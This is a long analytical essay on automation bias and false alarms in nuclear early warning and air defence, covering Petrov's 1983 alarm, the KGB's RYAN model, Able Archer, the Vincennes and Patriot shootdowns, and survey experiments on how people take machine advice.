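| Part of the story | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| A serious false alarm from the satellites, which the defence minister took up | Articles by Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, and a semi-official history that dates the alarm to July 1983 |
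| Software that misread the signal | Votintsev's account of the commission's findings |
| Sunlight reflecting from high clouds | Calculations by Forden and colleagues |
| The sequence of launches and the calls from superiors | Petrov's interviews |
| His reasons for doubting the alarm | Petrov's interviews |
| Investigators who tried to make him a scapegoat | Petrov's interviews |

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account, and the account fits the other evidence. But people who explain a quick decision years later tend to make it sound more orderly than it was. According to Shipler (2022), Petrov told Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds at 50-50, which sounds more like a guess under pressure than a deduction.

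### What the alarm could have set off

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that an officer who simply trusted the system might have reported an attack, and that the result could have been a worldwide nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, because Petrov's centre was near the bottom of a long chain:

1. The early-warning army and then the Air Defence Forces assessed an alarm and passed it to the General Staff.
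2. If the General Staff believed it, the duty officer there called the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff into a conference.
3. The conference could issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically transmit a launch order, and this command made transmission possible.
4. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
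5. Only after that would the leaders decide whether to launch.

Soviet planners had rejected launching on warning alone, partly because their radars gave too little time. In the early 1980s they were moving towards a form of launch under attack that was slower than the American version. Soviet missiles would launch after the first incoming warheads had exploded but before the rest arrived.

Bruce Blair was more pessimistic, believing that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. American intelligence also thought a Soviet launch on warning was possible, judging by *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Podvig has better evidence on procedure, since he relies partly on Soviet insiders. But he accepts that the equipment would have allowed a launch on warning,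 and frightened leaders may not follow procedure. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, suffered kidney failure at about the time of the alarm.

Experience had taught Soviet officers to be sceptical of warnings. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East showed a visiting party official how the system worked by running a simulated Chinese attack on the live computer. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 missile-force command centres, and that staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake.

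An alarm in January 1995 may have reached Russia's president. Russian radars detected a rocket that scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier rockets from the site, and its speed, height and discarded stages resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile. It was flying away from Russia, but a nuclear explosion high above the Earth on that path could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues think Russia's leaders were reassured because their satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. They also think the leaders may have tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert because they lacked similar information about submarines. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal through which leaders would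 issue the preliminary command. Podvig doubts this, since no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crews.

### Which of Petrov's doubts would survive

Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the computer. The best known is the one he told Hoffman, that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even that autumn, and knew that the system was new and prone to false alarms. Neither the satellite picture nor the radars showed a launch.

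The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Physics Today notes that radars would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. If a missile took 30 minutes to arrive and radars gave 15 minutes' warning, a blank radar screen during the first 15 minutes would have been no evidence either way. According to Podvig (1994), Soviet planners meant satellites and radars to confirm each other, but they never completed the radar network, so they relied more on the satellites.

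The table shows how far each reason would still apply with a system that its crew had learned to trust, or with a written summary in place of screens and data.

| Reason for doubt | With a trusted system | With a written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | Survives, because it concerns American strategy | Survives if the summary gives the number |
| A new and unreliable system | Disappears | Survives if the summary names the system and its record |
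| Nothing on radar | Survives, after enough time has passed | Survives if the summary mentions that radars detected nothing |
| Nothing in the satellite picture | Survives if somebody still looks | Disappears unless the reader can open the picture |
| A surprise attack is unlikely | Survives, but weakens in a crisis as the prior probability rises | The same, though alarming wording may weaken it further |

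The small number of missiles is the most durable reason for doubting the alarm because it requires no knowledge of the software. Even so, an officer who trusted the satellites could have interpreted it as an accidental launch or an opening strike against the leadership. Petrov was also lucky that the error showed so few missiles. If the clouds had produced 500 apparent launches, the number would have been a reason to believe the alarm.

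A written summary could leave out nearly all these reasons, including those that trust would leave intact. The sentence "Satellites have detected an American missile attack" would correctly report the computer's conclusion but omit everything that made Petrov doubt it. Facts about what did not happen, such as the blank radar screens, are especially easy to omit because someone summarising only the warning message would not see them. The Soviet system already removed some detail in 1983 by sorting alarms into categories such as "a single target" or "a massive launch", so anyone who received only the category did not get the count of missiles detected.

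Messmer also sees problems with neural networks, the kind of software behind language models. They might give leaders more time by analysing warning data faster, but people cannot easily trace how they reach a conclusion, and there is very little data from nuclear crises to train them on. Kania expects automation bias to grow as officers use algorithms every day. Researchers have since based a survey experiment on Petrov's choice.

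### The KGB's score of Soviet strength

The KGB designed its programme to warn of an attack well before anyone launched a missile. Its name, RYAN, came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack"; some documents add a V, for "surprise". The name covered both a computer model and a worldwide effort to collect signs of war.

Most public knowledge of the model comes from the Advisory Board's report, which the National Security Archive obtained in 2015 after a 12-year fight. The Board's reviewers read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Censors removed many of the report's sources before its release, so outsiders cannot tell who described the model or how much that person knew.

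Military and economic specialists developed the KGB's computer model in the mid-1970s. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States without such a tool. The database held about 40,000 weighted items covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts believed had decided the Second World War. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo received a monthly report.

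The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold; below it, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

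The report also contains a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the score, and thought the model's influence on its members was unclear. The Board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to these leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

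Nobody outside the KGB has published the formula, but an invented example shows how much a weighted score depends on the weights. Suppose the Soviet Union rates 80 against America's 100 in military power, 30 in economic output and 20 in technology. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the score is 40 + 9 + 4 = 53. If an analyst decides that the economy and technology matter more and changes the weights to 25%, 40% and 35%, the score falls to 20 + 12 + 7 = 39, which is below the critical threshold, even though neither country has changed.

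The thresholds had no better basis. No country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so the KGB had no cases from which to learn whether danger began at 40, at 20 or at any particular value. Engineers, by contrast, can estimate how often a satellite gives false alarms by comparing its alarms with real launches.

The larger problem was that the score measured strength, while the leaders wanted to know American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they counted a weak Soviet economy as evidence of an American threat. The Soviet Union was in fact losing ground, and a falling score could show that, but it could not show that the analysts' assumption was right.

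The fear also had a military basis. Soviet bombers were not on alert, and only 15% to 18% of missile submarines were normally at sea, so a surprise attack could have destroyed most of the force outside the silos. In late 1983 NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes. Those calculations apparently overestimated the missile's range. Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 km, but the Board put it at 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

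### How collectors supplied the signs of war

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* describes a speech in which he made it their main objective "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike. An order in those terms sets a very low threshold, because it covers missed attacks but not false alarms. Headquarters also wanted its list of signs by November, and some officers in the field thought the haste had produced poor questions.

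Some of the requirements were sensible, such as watching for changes at military bases. Others concerned the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, or activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Blood drives were on the list because a government expecting casualties might stock up on blood. But hospitals need blood in peacetime too, and the KGB's instructions, as the Board describes them, did not include checking how common these things normally were.

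None of the political officers who worked on RYAN in the KGB's London office believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still reported whatever matched the list. In March 1984 the office cabled a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise to Moscow as information "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The office also reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched the list, and headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting.

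The officers sent ambiguous information without clarification and, as was customary in the KGB, without naming specific sources. Readers in Moscow therefore could not tell that they were reading a newspaper story. Headquarters also sent its own interpretations back to London. It described a NATO plan for better communications in a crisis as another sign of preparation for a surprise attack. The Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' concern produced more reports that made them more concerned.

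These reports were almost worthless as evidence. Officers under orders to find signs of war would have sent a steady supply of them whether or not NATO was planning a war, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. From February 1983 the KGB required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new, which could have partly fixed the problem by putting quiet weeks on record. But officers in London often failed to send these reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding them.

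It is uncertain how much this material changed the model's score. Some of it entered the database, according to the Board, but the low score may have come mainly from economic and military statistics. The collectors and the model could each have supported the same fear without much affecting each other. They would still have looked to a Politburo member like two sources in agreement, though both started from the KGB's assumption that an attack was likely.

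### How dangerous was Able Archer?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. NATO held the exercise every year, but this time it tested new procedures and simulated a step-by-step rise from normal readiness to general alert. The Board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

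The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Commanders suspended nearly all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The KGB asked its offices in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending attack. By 11 November the alert was apparently over.

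The Board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It also admitted that the depth of this concern was hard to judge and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation. Documents later released by the National Security Archive support the view that the fear was real. According to History News Network, they include Politburo-level warnings about the risk of war from NATO's exercises that autumn.

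The leading sceptical account, Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), draws on archives from several former Warsaw Pact countries. Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky gave four versions of the story, and the documents he smuggled out do not link RYAN to Able Archer. Soviet officials' memoirs, otherwise frank about the period, do not mention the exercise. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, thought the shooting down of the Korean airliner was the most dangerous moment of the decade. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of East German intelligence in July 1981, two months after the speech to his own officers, that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

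Miles describes RYAN in 1983 as a "fledgling" project that was far from operational. This seems to contradict the Board, but the two may be describing different parts of the programme. The KGB could have been running a model of the strategic balance while still developing its system for combining reports from several countries. The dates partly support Miles, because London's most striking cables and the score of 45 date from 1984, after the exercise, and so cannot explain how Soviet leaders reacted to it.

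Miles makes a strong case against the claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched a nuclear attack. His case is weaker against the claim that their forces took the exercise seriously, because the evidence for the air force alert does not depend on Gordievsky. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw that alert as it happened. The lack of any mention in the memoirs also proves little about a secret alert, and many Soviet records remain closed. Most likely, worried commanders took precautions against an attack they did not really expect.

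Even a precautionary alert could have become dangerous if the other side had reacted to it. Perroots advised against raising the readiness of American forces, and those forces did not respond. The Board praised the decision but noted that the officers had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

American analysts also erred. In two 1984 estimates, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and they explained away contrary evidence. The Board recommended that, on questions this serious, analysts state how likely each plausible explanation is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Analysts might still have judged propaganda the most likely explanation for Soviet behaviour in 1983, but the president would also have seen that genuine fear was the most dangerous explanation to dismiss.

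## Two air-defence systems that destroyed the wrong aircraft: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 led to no missile launches, but air-defence crews, who protect ships and troops from aircraft and missiles, have fired by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. In 2003, early in the Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes's computers tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew reported it wrongly. The Patriot crews accepted their computers' mistaken classification of friendly aircraft as missiles.

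The fullest account of the airliner's destruction is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each added a review, and they disagreed about which errors had mattered.

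### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where American warships escorted tankers. An Iraqi jet had hit the American warship USS Stark by mistake in May 1987. New rules then made clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence reports predicted an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The crew of the Vincennes therefore had reason to think an attack from there was likely even before they detected an aircraft.

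On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes' helicopter, and the cruiser and a second American ship opened fire on the boats. The gun battle was still going on when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the Vincennes.

| Minutes after take-off | Distance (nautical miles) and altitude | What happened on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 miles | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
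| 2 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew begins radio warnings |
| 3 | 34 miles, 6,200 feet | The identification supervisor announces a military transponder code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 4 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge |
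| 5 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 6 | 16 miles, 11,200 feet | A sailor begins to report that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 7 | 10 miles, 13,000 feet | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet |

Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The ship had turned so hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where Rogers and the crew were directing the fight.

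### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles in one combat system. Its tapes preserved the radar and transponder data, which Navy analysts compared with the crew's reports and recollections.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
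| Transponder | Code 6760 only, in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | Code 1100 in a military mode, and code 6675 in the shared mode |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Veering off into an attack |

A transponder is a radio that answers an electronic query with a code. The identification supervisor queried an aircraft by selecting its symbol on a screen, but the equipment kept receiving replies from the same area even after the symbol had moved. The supervisor left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still receiving replies from Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left. The code it received, 1100, was genuine but came from another aircraft. Fogarty concluded that this was probably a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.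 Intelligence had linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s, so the supervisor announced an F-14, and somebody put that label on the large display. Aegis's central computers, which match codes to tracks, never matched this code to the airliner.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the published civilian flight schedule but wrongly reported that no flight was due. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

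The false altitude reports are harder to explain. Reports to the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who kept the command team up to date, began calling out a falling altitude at every pause on the internal circuit, and was shouting by the end. His own screen showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had swapped the range and altitude figures, or had read out only ranges, which listeners mistook for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit.

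Three other sailors supported the coordinator, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached the conclusion independently, because they were all listening to the same voices. Some memories were certainly wrong. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet before the missiles hit, but the tapes recorded that altitude 33 seconds after the impact, as the wreckage fell.

Rogers received most of this information by ear. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, which appeared only on a small readout at each console. He relied on an experienced air-warfare adviser, who had the correct altitude on a console directly ahead but passed on the coordinator's incorrect version without checking, and Rogers acted on it. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser told investigators.

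### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets, that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They offer the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's correct advice. Their source is an earlier policy paper that makes the same claim, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

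The Fogarty report contradicts them. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that identification was still "a matter for human judgment". The tapes contain an accurate track, an accurate altitude and a transponder code, but nothing that identifies the aircraft as civilian. The code could not establish that either, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode and followed civilian routes. An operator following standing instructions had first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy".

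Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, so the crew could not have rejected any. Instead, they neglected correct readings because of a belief that came from a machine. The identification supervisor saw a military code on a piece of equipment and did not ask which aircraft had sent it, which is closer to trusting a machine too much than too little.

The available readings supported a better judgement. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled evaluating it as a regular civilian flight and said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little record of attacking ships. Unlike the Vincennes, however, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner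 was not heading straight for it.

### How much the errors mattered

Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crist also suspected that the last report of a rapid descent was pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because he thought correct reports would still have left Rogers with an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and would not answer the radio.

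The order of events supports Crist's view. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent. But he was also running out of room to use his missiles in that same half minute, so nobody can say which of the two pressures led him to fire. Investigators could not recover what Rogers's console displayed, so that part of the account rests on testimony.

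Crowe was not a neutral reviewer, because he had given the public the first American account. He had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with Fogarty's findings. All three points were wrong, and they closely match what the crew believed, including a speed of 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour). The ship's written report, hours after the shootdown, had repeated that speed, the descent and the F-14 label. The regional commander could not check them because he had no usable live data link to the ship. The errors were corrected only when analysts read the tapes.

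### How Patriot classified two aircraft as missiles

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, and reports to a battalion headquarters. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator must authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, explains how this happened. The Patriot's computer classified targets by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered a transponder query. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon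 that homes in on radars, were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The Tornado met them because it was descending and its transponder did not respond.

The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew had no warning of it. A second, simpler identification code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft.

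The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But if the target had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

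The Army responded with a safeguard that contributed to the next accident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the accident in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries left the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. When the system later reported a ballistic missile, a tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the computer was still in automatic mode, this order caused the first available launcher to fire, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

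There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, though in his earlier report he said only that the system misclassified the aircraft. An operator could still abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight. The director had either never known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure, and the system left few other chances for a person to intervene.

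### Why the crews trusted the display

An engineer told Hawley that the manufacturer had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that entered service briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where leaving the battle to a computer made some sense. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous signals. Hawley describes its logic as "brittle", meaning that it performs poorly in cases its designers did not foresee.

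The Army first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too fast for a person to control each step. Its apparent success made the Army confident, and by 2002 official guidance made automatic mode the default. Hawley had begun to warn against this in 1992. Tests had also shown that the computer sometimes misclassified targets. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that neither the software upgrades nor the operators' training fully dealt with the problem.

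Training taught operators to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It consisted largely of drills, and the Army tested crews on the same drills, so they could pass every test without facing a case in which the computer was wrong. The UK board also found that training had neglected false alarms and the particular threats Iraq posed. The Army often put inexperienced people in the key posts.

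Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane worried about operators' "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley thought alertness was only part of the problem. As Patriot gained more automatic functions, its operators had become supervisors, whose job was to catch whatever the computer handled badly. They could not do that job well in an emergency without having learned how the system fails, and its designers had not worked out which cases it would handle badly or whether a person could catch them in the time available.

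Hawley had a stake in this argument, since he had predicted trouble and nobody had acted. The UK board and the Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about training. The three findings are only partly independent, because Hawley drew on the Army's inquiries and the panel heard briefings from the same investigators. The UK board, however, had its own access to the wreckage and witness statements.

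The Defense Science Board's figures show how badly the automatic approach suited this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. American crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the 11 targets they fired on. As with warnings of rare attacks, a tiny error rate still meant that a large share of engagements were mistakes. The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles was also the best reason the crew that shot down the Tornado had to doubt their screen, but nothing in their training had prepared them to use it.

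### Comparing the errors

In the Iraqi cases the mistake began in the computer, and people failed to stop it. Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the classification against. The aircraft's transponder was silent and the link to headquarters was poor. An expert might have hesitated, but it is far from certain that a better-trained crew with the same equipment and the same minute to decide would have held fire. Automation bias explains the F/A-18 shootdown even less well, because the director gave an order without understanding what the computer would do with it, rather than accepting its advice to fire.

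The Vincennes crew could have seen the correct data at a glance, and they had more than three minutes to look. More automation, such as an arrow beside the track to show that the aircraft was climbing, might have helped them. More automation would not have helped the Tornado, because the error was in the automated classification.

Both crews also treated silence as evidence of hostility. Flight 655 did not answer repeated radio warnings, but Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. The Vincennes crew also pointed a fire-control radar at the airliner, which would warn a fighter pilot, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect it. An airliner was therefore about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, so silence should hardly have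 changed the odds that Flight 655 was hostile. The Tornado's silent transponder was stronger evidence, since most friendly aircraft should have answered. But the Defense Science Board found that the coalition's encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, so silence was a weaker sign of hostility than the classification rules assumed.

### Does organisation explain the difference?

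In a CSET paper, Kahn and colleagues compare the two cases. Aegis and Patriot have similar settings that allow a crew to identify targets by hand, let the computer identify them, or let it fire unless somebody intervenes. They write that the Army built its doctrine and training around trust in the machine, while the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each target and taught them to question the equipment. They conclude that organisations can create or reduce automation bias through such choices, though they accept that neither approach prevents every accident.

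This argument is well supported for Patriot. Official guidance favoured automatic mode, and the British and American reviews all criticised the training. But the UK board listed doctrine and training as one of eight contributory factors, and said that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented the shot.

CSET's argument is much weaker on the Navy. Its main evidence for the Navy's sceptical training is a manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned. The manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction. But the same passage requires sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply, a rule that a Patriot crew could have followed in shooting down the Tornado.

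The two systems also faced different threats. Patriot crews were mainly expecting ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, whereas the Vincennes crew was tracking an airliner approaching at 380 knots. That difference alone could explain much of the Army's preference for automation. Three shootdowns, 15 years apart, are too few to separate the effects of training from those of mission, equipment and luck, especially when nobody has counted how often crews of either system correctly held fire.

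Organisation did matter on the Vincennes, though in a more local way than CSET describes. To get better advice, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him. This put an inexperienced officer in the post that would normally have checked incoming reports, and Rogers lost a second person who might have caught errors in the advice he received. Fogarty's medical advisers thought that the tactical information coordinator had stepped in because he saw the new officer as weak. The officer beside Rogers was also handling radio traffic with other commanders.

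CSET is probably right that training made the Patriot crews more trusting, but the comparison does not establish that a different attitude to machines caused the Navy's error.

### What changed afterwards

Fogarty's recommendations addressed the specific faults. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and to find a way to make the transponder equipment follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Crowe wanted a simple indication of "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty also proposed exercises in which target drones would fly like airliners among simulated attackers, and a study of how stress affects crews on such complex ships. He suggested that radio warnings should quote the aircraft's transponder code, so that the pilot would know the warning was for that aircraft, but Crist considered the existing wording adequate.

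The report did not end anyone's career. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a private letter of censure for failing to check the altitude, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe argued that a captain in battle has to rely on his team and cannot check all the data himself. This is true, but relying on the team makes the quality of its summary more important, and checking an altitude reading takes only a second. The display changes would make that check easier. The 1991 manual suggests that doubts about identification equipment entered training, but it is not evidence that crews made fewer mistakes.

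After the Tornado's loss, British commanders called for a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure and a test of the transponder after each take-off. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was introducing these measures. They are promising because they address a known cause and do not depend on anyone's judgement in the last minute.

The American reforms were broader. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley's team wrote guides to supervising automated systems, and the Army developed a software upgrade to address many of the problems seen in Iraq. Testing whether these changes worked is difficult because a fair trial must include a few enemy missiles among a great many friendly aircraft. After tests in 2004 and 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational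 testing, advised that assessing a whole battalion would require simulators that could reproduce these conditions.

There is little evidence that crews became better at catching the computer's errors. A few years without a friendly shootdown would prove little, since such accidents happen only when there is both heavy air traffic and a real missile threat. Hawley, who had good reason to report success, wrote in 2017 that the Army still did not fully understand why a level of automation designed for nuclear war was wrong for Patriot. He had also become less optimistic about people's ability to supervise such systems safely.

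## Experiments on how people use machine advice in military decisions

Accident reports show that crews sometimes follow a machine's mistake, but not how often, because nobody records the occasions when a crew spotted a bad reading and ignored it. In an experiment, researchers can give hundreds of people the same kind of wrong advice and count how many take it. The experiments are less realistic, however, because most participants so far have been civilians or cadets answering questions on a screen.

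### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds per round.

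In most rounds a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers varied three things at random:

- the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained;
- its advice was either right or wrong.

In the remaining rounds, about one in nine, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood.

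People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates the adviser's influence. The advice was right or wrong at random and there were only two possible answers, so it should have contradicted people about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer the adviser supported, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of all disagreements.

Deferring to the AI was often reasonable. In practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice that might be better. Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

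Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The curve is plausible, but its upper end depends on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

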